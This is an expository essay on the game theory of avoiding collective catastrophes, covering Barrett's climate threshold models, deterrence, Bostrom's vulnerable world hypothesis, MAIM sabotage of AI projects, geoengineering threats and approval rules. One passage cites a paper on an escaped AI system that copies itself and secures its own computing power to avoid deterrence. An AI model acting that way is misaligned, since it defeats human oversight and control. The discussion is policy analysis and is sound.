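Barrett's main model has N countries. Country i cuts its emissions by qᵢ, and Q is the sum of all the cuts. The country's payoff is

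bQ − cqᵢ²/2, minus X if Q is below the threshold T.

Here b is the benefit to each country of slowing gradual climate change by one unit, c sets how fast the cost of cutting rises, and X is each country's loss from a catastrophe. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the countries together if

X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − bN/c)²,

but a country will do its share, given that the others do theirs, only if

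X ≥ (c/2)(T/N − b/c)².

In both formulas, the term in brackets is the gap between a country's share of the necessary cut and the cut that would make sense if there were no catastrophe to avoid.

Barrett's example has twenty countries, b = c = 1 and T = 600, so each country's share is 30 units. A country that cuts 1 unit instead of 30 saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in ordinary benefits, so it comes out 420.5 ahead if it ignores the catastrophe. The loss X from a catastrophe then leads to three different situations:

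| Loss to each country | Situation |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | Avoiding the catastrophe isn't worth the cost, even for all twenty together |
| 50 to 420.5 | A prisoner's dilemma: all gain if all do their share, but each gains by slacking |
| Above 420.5 | A coordination problem: each does its share if it expects the others to |

At X = 500, a treaty works much as it does in the six-player game. If one country left, the others could reduce their cuts so that it would have to cut 32.6 units to prevent the catastrophe, more than the 30 it would have cut as a member. A treaty is still necessary, because if every other country cuts only 1 unit, no country will cut the remaining 581 units alone.

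When X is between 50 and 420.5, the members could threaten to let the catastrophe happen if any country leaves. The threat would deter a country only if X were at least 211.5, but when X is that high, the remaining nineteen would rather make up the shortfall than carry out the threat. The treaty therefore fails throughout this range. The range exists only because the cuts also slow gradual climate change, which makes them more valuable to the group than to any single country. If b were zero, both conditions would require X to be at least 450, and countries could coordinate to avoid any catastrophe worth avoiding.

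### An unknown threshold

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference to this result. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000. A country that cares only about its average payoff treats this as a loss of 500, which is still above 420.5, and a country that slacks still causes the whole expected loss.

If nobody knows where the threshold is, however, a slightly smaller cut makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive a simple dividing line for a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between Tmin and Tmax. If the most expensive units of cuts cost c each, countries can coordinate on complete safety only if

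X ≥ (c − b)(Tmax − Tmin).

In their example, ten players buy chips that stand for emission cuts. The most expensive chips cost €1, every chip returns €0.05 to each player, and missing the threshold costs each player €15. A player who buys one fewer of the €1 chips saves €0.95. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155 chips, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50 for that player, so nobody holds back. If it lies between 140 and 160, the expected loss is only €0.75, so everybody holds back. The chip would still be well worth buying for the group, because it costs €1 and brings the ten players €0.50 in ordinary benefits and €7.50 in reduced risk. Coordination fails once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, and groups in their laboratory did far better when the range was slightly narrower than that than when it was slightly wider.

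The same happens in the example with twenty countries if the threshold could lie anywhere from 550 to 650. To be completely safe, each country must cut 32.5 units. Leaving out the last unit saves it 31.5 and raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, so X must be at least 3,150 before every country will do its full share. With a known threshold, 420.5 was enough. The loss that makes complete safety worthwhile for the group rises much less, from 50 to 78. (Barrett's own table gives 9,923 instead of 3,150, but that number doesn't follow from the paper's formula for a country's best choice.)

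Even this example favours cooperation, because the range has a definite upper end at which countries know they are safe. A bell curve has no such point that countries could set as a treaty target, and Barrett finds that the thickness of its tails matters little. The real uncertainty about the climate is also wide, as Barrett cites evidence from the Earth's past that the large polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Not knowing the threshold can therefore lead each country to cut emissions less, even when it gives countries good reason to cut more together.

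More research could narrow the range. A system near a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which may give some warning. But Barrett points out that watching for this slowdown can miss thresholds or signal ones that don't exist, and that it works only when the threshold is already close and stopping quickly is expensive. Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line also implies that research may change nothing until it narrows the range enough. In their game, cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave it far too wide.

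Self-interested actors also have little reason to pay for research into where the threshold lies. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) proves that knowing the threshold is never worth more to an actor than the cost of contributing, because the knowledge can only prevent a wasted contribution or prompt a worthwhile one. For example, suppose contributing costs 1, a disaster costs each member of the group 10, and the threshold is equally likely to be low or high. If an actor has a 30% chance of being decisive when the threshold is low and none when it is high, contributing gains the actor 2 on average when it is low and loses 1 when it is high. An uninformed actor contributes and gains 0.5 on average, while an informed one contributes only when the threshold is low and gains 1 on average. The actor would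 therefore pay at most 0.5 to learn the threshold, even though the answer could help save 10 for every member of the group. In the paper's simulations, cheap information made groups more successful, but expensive information made them less so. Sharing information within the group allowed cooperation to start at lower levels of risk.

### The millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms

In *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016), Barrett applies this reasoning about the climate to the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control. Some of these cases fit the model much better than others.

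The millennium bug, also called Y2K, was a flaw in computer programs that stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Barrett's 2013 paper gives it as an example of a catastrophe whose threshold was certain but whose loss was uncertain. Everyone knew the date but not how bad the failures would be, and governments and companies acted. Story and Crawford (2001), in *Y2K*, describe how a group called Global 2000 organised a largely voluntary effort to protect the world's financial system.

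People still disagree about whether the Y2K danger was real. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent was unproductive or misdirected. A writer in Gulf Times who worked on the repairs replies that they prevented tens of thousands of failures. The writer also describes a medical program that did fail in January 2000 and wrongly told women at high risk that they needed no further tests. Barrett thinks that we will never know who is right and that the theory fits either view.

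But the case is weak evidence for the theory. The known threshold was a deadline, not a total amount of work the world had to complete. A bank that repaired its own computers protected itself whatever other banks did, so much of the work needed no coordination. The model applies better to networks such as payment systems, where one bank's failure could spread to others.

Drug resistance is closer to the climate problem. Resistant microbes thrive where people use a drug heavily, but resistance can be a handicap where they don't. Barrett explains that there is then a critical level of use, below which ordinary microbes outcompete resistant ones. If doctors knew that level, a country could in principle ration the drug to stay below it. But the level is hard to measure and may differ between microbes, and a single prescription hardly changes the odds of crossing it. A patient gets the whole benefit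 of an antibiotic and bears almost none of the added risk, so free riding is likely. The model fits less well where resistance is no handicap, because there may then be no safe level of use.

Barrett recounts a story from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. Some people once speculated that the atmosphere could tolerate only so many nuclear explosions before the next one destroyed all life. Schelling recalled the idea that, if anyone could establish the limit, it would be good to set off enough bombs to get close to it, because nobody would then dare to use another. This would turn a catastrophe that takes many explosions into one that any nuclear power could cause alone, and everyone would know it. Barrett jokingly suggests doing something similar for the climate, with a machine that would set off a catastrophe at a fixed level of greenhouse gases.

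Actual arms control fits the model less well. A nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, resembles an uncertain climate threshold because it would take many explosions and nobody knows exactly how many. But a country with a large arsenal might cross the threshold alone, and even a few explosions would be a catastrophe for the cities they hit. Countries also build weapons to influence each other, whereas they emit carbon dioxide as a by-product of other activities.

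### When nobody knows how many it takes

Actors may not know whether one of them could cause the catastrophe alone. Suppose there are ten actors, and the catastrophe takes either one dangerous act or three. The table shows how likely one actor's choice is to determine whether the catastrophe happens, depending on how likely each of the others is to act dangerously.

| Chance that each other actor acts | Decisive if k = 1 | Decisive if k = 3 | Decisive if both are equally likely |
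|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.3% | 46% |
| 5% | 63% | 6% | 35% |
| 20% | 13% | 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |

Suppose each actor gains 1 by acting and loses 4 if the catastrophe happens, so that refraining makes sense when its act has at least a 25% chance of being decisive. An actor can then make the same reckless choice by overestimating or underestimating k, the number of actors it takes to cause the catastrophe. If the others each act 5% of the time, an actor who believes k is 3 will consider its own act harmless and go ahead. If k is really 1, that act will very likely be what causes the catastrophe. If the others each act 20% of the time, an actor who believes k is 1 will see no point in refraining, since somebody else will probably act anyway. If k is really 3, refraining would have been worthwhile. An actor who wants to go ahead can therefore justify it by adopting whichever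 belief about k provides an excuse.

An actor who admits not knowing k should refrain in the careful group, because a 35% chance of being decisive is enough for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. In the less careful group the chance is 22%, so the actor should go ahead unless the loss is at least 4.6 times the gain. The unilateralist's curse also returns if the actors form separate opinions about k. When k is really 1 and each of ten actors has an independent 10% chance of believing that the catastrophe takes several actors, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them makes that mistake.

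Experience may not correct the mistake. Conitzer notes that an attempt to start recursive self-improvement in AI can fail. A developer whose early attempts failed may conclude that the next one is harmless too, or that a disaster would take many attempts. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the developer should have believed at the start. If k was equally likely to be 1 or 10, one harmless act shows that nine more are needed. If k was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the first act has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. After five harmless acts, the sixth has a 20% chance, and after eight, the ninth has a 50% chance.

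## Deterrence when many actors could cause or stop the harm

An actor who sees no other reason for restraint may still hold back if somebody threatens consequences for the dangerous act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay about deterring dangerous AI projects, lists seven conditions for such a threat to work. The unwanted act must be impossible without crossing a red line, which the threatener must be able to monitor and explain clearly. The other side must believe that the threatener could carry out the threat, and that it would. The threatened consequences must outweigh the gain from the act, and the other side must care about gains and losses. The consequences may be a punishment, such as sanctions, or a denial of success, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would probably fail.

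### A threat that has to work on everyone

A penalty can deter people even when fear of the catastrophe doesn't. In the candle house, a tenant who expects the neighbour to light candles gains 1 by lighting them too, because the fire risk exists anyway. An expected fine of more than 1 makes refraining the dominant strategy, since the fine depends only on the tenant's own conduct. If there are ten tenants and each thinks every other tenant is 90% likely to refrain, an expected fine of 0.42 is enough to deter them.

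But a catastrophe may leave nobody to impose the penalty. A threat meant to prevent a global disaster therefore has to apply to preparations for the dangerous act or still be enforceable after the disaster.

Suppose threats independently deter each of n actors with probability d. If any one actor can cause the harm, the threats must deter all n, which happens with probability dⁿ.

| Chance of deterring each actor | 2 actors | 9 actors | 100 actors | 10,000 actors |
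|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 91% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

When any one actor can prevent the catastrophe, deterring a single actor is enough. If a threat has an independent 50% chance of deterring each of ten actors, it will deter at least one of them 99.9% of the time.

Threats only affect decisions, so even perfect deterrence leaves the risk that somebody causes the catastrophe by mistake.

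### Finding the culprit

A threat of punishment loses its force if nobody can tell whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender who faces several possible attackers and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one, but has unreliable evidence about who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they become more aggressive too.

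For example, suppose each of ten states has a 1% chance of attacking in a given year. After an attack, the defender finds evidence that is ten times as likely if state A did it as if any other state did. The probability that A is guilty rises from 10% to 53%. Now suppose state B becomes nine times as likely to attack as before. The same evidence then makes A only 37% likely to be guilty. If the defender retaliates only when it is more than half sure, A can now attack without punishment, even though neither A nor the evidence has changed.

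Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always blamed Russia and China for cyberattacks, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity. In slides published by the research company NSI (2019), the three researchers recommend focusing retaliation on the adversaries that are easiest to deter rather than the most aggressive ones. Retaliating against a state that would attack anyway achieves little. They also conclude that better attribution technology doesn't always improve deterrence. For instance, more precise evidence can leave a defender too unsure to retaliate when cruder evidence would have convinced it.

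### People whom no threat deters

Deterrence would fail against people who do not mind the punishment, even if the police caught every culprit. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never use one, but he thinks that any large population includes an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, perhaps out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. If one person in a million belongs to this group, it has about 8,000 members worldwide.

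Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the gravest crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

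"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes three kinds of vulnerability besides easy bombs. In a world with a "safe first strike", a powerful state could destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. In "worse global warming", many people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. The actors in both cases have ordinary motives, so penalties could change their behavior if somebody had the power to impose them. Deterrence would not help with "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment that everyone considers safe destroys the planet.

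Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the residual has 10,000 members, all with access to the weapon, and the number needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the residual to 5,000 saves civilisation only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is 7.5%.

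### Bostrom's remedies and the objections to them

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He thinks the first two could offer only partial protection. Policing would have to stop people before they act. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything they record to an AI system. If the system flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and may send the police or a drone. Global governance is necessary because a single state that refuses to monitor its citizens could leave the whole world exposed, and because domestic policing does not stop states from attacking each other.

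The policing would have to be almost perfect. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and a single success were enough, a 90% chance of survival would require the police to stop all but one in 76,000 attempts. Limiting access to the means of building the weapon is much less intrusive, where it is possible. If only 10,000 specialists could build it, and they were no more destructive than other people, the chance that any of them belonged to the residual would be only 1%. Bostrom suggests screening the staff of certain biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine. Such measures would help only until the technology becomes easy enough for anyone to use.

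Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the residual isn't a fixed group. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates many such people, so surveillance could enlarge the group it is supposed to control. If it doubled the residual, the police could miss no more than one attempt in 152,000. But a novel is thin evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, but the map could also help a would-be destroyer find them.

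Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a "global security elite" running the system could pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes worldwide surveillance partly because it could make totalitarian rule permanent. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure, and he does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. But he argues that such a system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. The world might therefore have to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, but a future tyrant could still use it.

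Other critics question the danger itself. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to destructive individuals. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a contrary "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such destructive capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, but takes both possibilities seriously. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, warns that as systems come to depend on each other, civilisation could collapse without anyone wanting it to, a danger that policing would not reduce. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a single factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it.

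An AI system that has escaped human control could also be impossible to deter. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, lawsuits and perhaps even force might do little to deter a system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The paper recommends monitoring and teams ready to respond.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The power to cause a catastrophe can also be a bargaining tool. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts Thomas Schelling's example of two climbers who are roped together at the edge of a crevasse and disagree about what to do next. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (later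 edition, Schelling 1980).

Suppose each climber would lose 100 in a fall, and the second climber would lose 1 by giving in. The second climber should give in once the risk of a fall exceeds 1%. If the first climber would gain 3 by winning the argument, it is worth running a risk of up to 3% to win. Any risk between 1% and 3% is therefore large enough to persuade the second climber to give in and small enough for the first to accept. A climber who cares more about the dispute or fears the fall less has more leverage, so seeming reckless can help.

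In a game where any one actor can cause a catastrophe, each actor can gain leverage over all the others by risking one. If each of ten actors runs a 2% risk once a year to win a dispute, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18% a year. Most of the people at risk are bystanders, who can't end the dispute by giving in.

Automatic retaliation is another way to make a threat credible. After a devastating nuclear attack, retaliating would no longer save anyone, so an attacker might hope the surviving leaders won't do it. A machine that retaliates without their approval removes that hope, but only if the attacker knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built such a machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber attacks. The machine also prevents leaders from overruling a false alarm. If nine states each had one with a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake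 in a given year, the chance of at least one such launch in fifty years would be 36%.

An essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends that the United States use Schelling's approach to deter China. When only two states are involved, each at least knows whose demands the risk is meant to support.

### From two nuclear states to nine

Nuclear deterrence between two states depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In the nuclear example based on Tan's model, a first strike with an 80% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 37.5. If the chance of success is 10%, the prize must exceed 1,000. Bostrom notes that strategists credit submarines in particular with securing a second strike, since an attacker would struggle to find and destroy them all. For a time the United States also kept nuclear bombers continuously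 in the air, which was expensive and made accidental or unauthorised attacks more likely.

Nine states now have nuclear weapons, which makes 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs that could go to war. If each pair had a 0.1% chance of nuclear war in a given year, the chance of at least one such war would be 3.5%. This estimate exaggerates the danger because many of the pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies. But any of the other seven nuclear states could also draw a pair into war, by accident or on purpose. There are 252 such combinations of a pair and a third state, and there would be none if only two states had nuclear weapons.

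Schelling was already concerned with attacks that start from accidents, false alarms or mischief in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. Suppose a nuclear weapon explodes in a port and nobody claims responsibility. If the victim is one of two nuclear states, it has one obvious suspect, but if it is one of nine, it has eight. A state that wanted two rivals to destroy each other could exploit their mutual suspicion. If the victim has a force that can survive a further attack, it can wait for better evidence before it retaliates.

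Arsenals are also harder to limit when more than two states are involved. Suppose each state wants 200 warheads to survive a surprise attack, and each attacking warhead destroys an average of 0.4 of the victim's warheads. With two equally armed states, each needs M = 200 + 0.4M warheads, or 333. With three, a state that prepares for a joint attack by both rivals needs M = 200 + 0.8M, or 1,000. Each rival faces three times as many warheads as the state would need against that rival alone, and may see them as preparation for a first strike. With four equally armed states, no number is enough, because three attackers would destroy more warheads than the victim has.

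This assumes that all the rivals attack together, which is a very cautious way to plan. Making warheads harder to destroy helps much more than building more of them. If each attacking warhead destroyed an average of only 0.05 of a warhead, three states would need 222 warheads each and nine states would need 333 each.

Fear can multiply in the same way. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small chance of attack could grow because each of two players fears what the other fears. Adding players might increase the risk further. Suppose a state's probability of striking first is 1% plus a tenth of the sum of the other states' probabilities. With two states, each has a 1.1% chance of striking first. With nine that all fear each other equally, each has a 5% chance.

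### Sabotage as a power to prevent

Other actors can try to stop a dangerous project instead of punishing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to AI and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

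MAIM combines the two basic games, since any state with a project could cause the catastrophe and any rival could stop that project. Suppose each state has one dangerous project and each of the others has an independent 50% chance of stopping it. The middle column of the table shows the chance that every project is stopped. The last column is for the case where each rival also has a 5% chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake.

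| States | All dangerous projects fail | A given harmless project comes under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 10% |
| 5 | 72% | 19% |
| 9 | 97% | 34% |

Adding states helps here, whereas it weakens deterrence by punishment. But the most suspicious rival can end a harmless project, another case of the unilateralist's curse. The middle column is also optimistic, because defences that defeat one saboteur may defeat them all, and because each rival would rather let another take the risk of starting a war, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

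*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents such as Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The paper argues that a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it.

MIRI doubts that states could see enough of their rivals' AI work to know when to attack. Hendrycks, in a post that the essay quotes, suggests a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. By then it may be too late to respond, and a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but they would need the findings of those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

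Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that a red line need not be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But the decisive steps in AI research might look like ordinary work, which would make them harder to notice than an attack on a power grid.

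MIRI also argues that sabotage would only delay a project, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, though more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a delay is useful, since a state that has to protect its project has less to spend on research. They add that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

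Critics at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state loses its project whether it abandons the project or a rival destroys it, so the state may as well try. Suppose the state gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it tries and fails. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 91% of the time. If rivals would also do 90 worth of damage to other targets after stopping the project, a 50% success rate would be enough to deter the state. If sabotage is unreliable, the threat therefore has to include wider attacks, which are more likely to start a war. If the state also expects to lose 50 because a rival will win unless it succeeds first, sabotage has to succeed 94% of the time to deter it without the wider attacks and 60% with them. MAIM therefore works better if each state believes that its rivals' projects will fail too.

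*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and computer security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race would tempt states to attack each other even without MAIM, and that agreed escalation steps, inspections and regular talks would make this less dangerous. They also reject comparisons with nuclear deterrence, such as Wildeford and Delaney's in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because MAIM stops a project before it succeeds and so doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. The sabotage itself doesn't depend on either, but a state that blames the wrong rival for a ruined data centre may retaliate against it, so attribution still matters for keeping the peace.

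Detection is easier if states act earlier. MIRI proposes red lines around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than research. States may be less willing to accept such limits, because they would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Threatening to undo the cooling

Weitzman's free driver can impose its preferred amount of solar geoengineering because nobody else can reverse the cooling. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, 2018) examines what happens if others can. Counter-geoengineering could mean releasing a warming agent or physically disrupting the cooling programme. Sanctions or military threats might stop a small country, but a powerful one could ignore them, so some observers expect its opponents to threaten counter-geoengineering.

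Suppose too much cooling is three times as bad as too little for the five nations that prefer levels 1 to 5. The fifth nation can impose level 5, for a total loss of 7.5. If the first can easily cancel any cooling above level 1, the fifth gains nothing by adding more. The world then gets level 1, with a total loss of 2.5, close to the minimum of 2.25. But if too little cooling were three times as bad as too much, the loss would be 7.5 at level 1 and 2.5 at level 5, so the first nation's threat to cancel cooling would make the outcome worse.

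The threat is credible only if the first nation would rather pay to cancel the excess than live with it, and it works best if the fifth nation can't respond. If both can keep adding to their programmes, they may spend heavily cancelling each other's efforts. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) concludes that the threat creates governance problems that outweigh geoengineering's low cost, and favours cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air.

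Finus and Furini (2024), in *On the credibility of threats to avoid the deployment of solar geoengineering*, show that a climate agreement among all countries can be stable if its members threaten to geoengineer when a country leaves. The side effects must be bad enough to deter a country from leaving, but not so bad that the others would never carry out the threat. Suppose cutting emissions costs each member 8, and one country's departure would cause every country 3 in extra climate damage. A country that leaves while the others keep cutting gains 5. If the others would instead stop cutting and geoengineer, with side effects that do D in harm to every country, leaving is worthwhile only when D is below 8. If the others kept cutting after a departure, they would each lose 11 (8 for the cuts and 3 in climate damage), so they prefer geoengineering only when D is below 11. In this example, the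 threat is both credible and effective if D is between 8 and 11.

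## Commitments and decision rules for each kind of game

The members of a climate agreement who threaten to geoengineer want to influence a country that might leave. Actors can also make commitments that bind their own later choices or make those choices depend on what others do. Useful commitments differ considerably depending on whether one actor alone can cause the catastrophe or prevent it.

### Covering everyone or naming someone

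In a candle house with ten tenants, each should give up candles only if every other tenant is at least 95.6% likely to do the same. Suppose nine of them can sign a pledge that nobody can break unnoticed. They would then have only the tenth tenant to worry about, and they should sign only if that tenant is at least 67% likely to give up candles.

The pledge therefore has to cover everyone who owns candles, and the tenants have to be able to check on each other. These two conditions are enough in this game. In games where damages add up and an actor gains by acting even if everyone else refrains, the penalty for breaking the pledge must also be larger than that gain.

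When any one actor can prevent the catastrophe, naming one to do it is more useful than getting many to sign a commitment. Suppose again that ten actors would each gain 10 from a rescue, that an attempt costs 1, and that 5% of attempts fail. If all ten decide separately, there is an 8.2% chance that nobody succeeds. Naming one actor in advance lowers this to 5%, and naming a backup who steps in after a failure lowers it to 0.25%.

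But the backup gives the named actor a reason to do nothing. The named actor gets 8.98 on average by acting and 9.5 by leaving the job to the backup. If all ten players share the cost of every attempt, the named actor gets 9.87 by acting and 9.4 by leaving it to the backup, and so acts. The backup also has to notice a failure in time to act.

### How many people must approve

Institutions can often choose k. If any scientist at a laboratory can start a dangerous experiment, the staff are in an any-one-can-cause game. If three of them have to sign first, any one of the three can prevent it. Weitzman's supermajority rule for geoengineering and the imagined vote in the principle of conformity also raise the number who must agree.

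Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extremes for organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, such as a market, a project goes ahead if any one decision maker accepts it. In a hierarchy, every level has to accept it. They show that a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, but also more bad ones.

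Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, cover the rules in between. If n people judge a project separately and each approves it with probability p, the chance that at least k approve is the sum, from j = k to j = n, of

C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Suppose three approvers each wrongly agree to 1% of harmful acts and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones.

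| Approvals needed | Harmful acts that go ahead | Good acts that the group misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

The best number of approvals to require depends on β, the total harm of all the bad proposals divided by the total benefit of all the good ones. In this example, one approval is best if β is below 0.92, two if it is between 0.92 and 818, and three (unanimity) only if it is above 818. If half of all proposals are bad, unanimity is therefore best only when a bad act does more than 818 times as much harm as a good act does good. Few business decisions have a ratio that high, but releasing a dangerous virus could.

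Sah and Stiglitz find that a simple majority is best when both kinds of error are equally likely and β is 1. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the number required should grow by less than the committee does. They also point out that a hierarchy can apply the unanimity rule with fewer reviews, because its upper levels see only what the lower ones have passed. With the error rates above, an average of 1.01 approvers would review a harmful proposal, instead of three.

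This assumes that the approvers err independently. If a tenth of each approver's wrong approvals come from a shared cause, such as the same misleading report, harmful acts go ahead 0.12% of the time when two approvals are required and 0.10% when three are. Requiring the third approval then prevents almost no additional harmful acts, but it still raises the share of good acts the group misses from 3% to 27%.

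American rules for nuclear weapons must balance the same two errors. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. The two-person rule serves the second aim. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) describes the rule as a way to stop a lone person from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. The instruction allows exceptions in emergencies that immediately threaten the staff or the weapon. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, crews in missile silos must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

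A second person helps only if they can recognise a mistake, so a Department of Defense manual requires both members of the team to be able to detect incorrect procedures. The Department also bars people with Sigma 14 clearance from two-person teams with access to a weapon. That clearance covers information on how someone might detonate a weapon without authorisation, so its holders could presumably deceive an ordinary partner. But the two-person rule applies only to those who handle the weapons, and the President can order their use without a second person's agreement.

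An approval rule binds only the institution that adopts it. Suppose ten laboratories each consider one harmful experiment, and each requires approval from two of three people. The chance that at least one experiment goes ahead is 0.3%. If one of the ten laboratories lets a single person decide, the chance rises to 1.3%, and that laboratory accounts for most of it.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

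Governments that can't impose a rule on each other can make their promises conditional. Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have this rule.

A clause that delays an agreement until everyone has signed makes it safe to sign. If the ten tenants agree to give up candles once all ten have signed, a tenant who signs loses nothing if the others don't. No tenant has to guess whether the others will sign, but they still have to trust each other to keep the agreement once it binds.

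The clause can also make each member decisive. In the earlier example, ten farms share a well that runs dry if five of them irrigate. Irrigating earns a farm 4, and a dry well costs it 10. A farm that had to guess what the others would do never had more than a 26% chance of being decisive. If six farms sign a treaty that lapses when any of them leaves, and everyone irrigates after it lapses, each member is certain to be decisive and would lose 6 by leaving. The treaty works less well if one of the other four farms would quickly replace a member that left. That farm, like the countries in Barrett's model that make up a shortfall, would rather abstain than let the well run dry.

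Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that would like to free-ride accept minimum participation clauses. In their model, countries choose the minimum themselves before deciding whether to join. The treaty that forms includes only some of the countries, and the minimum keeps it stable.

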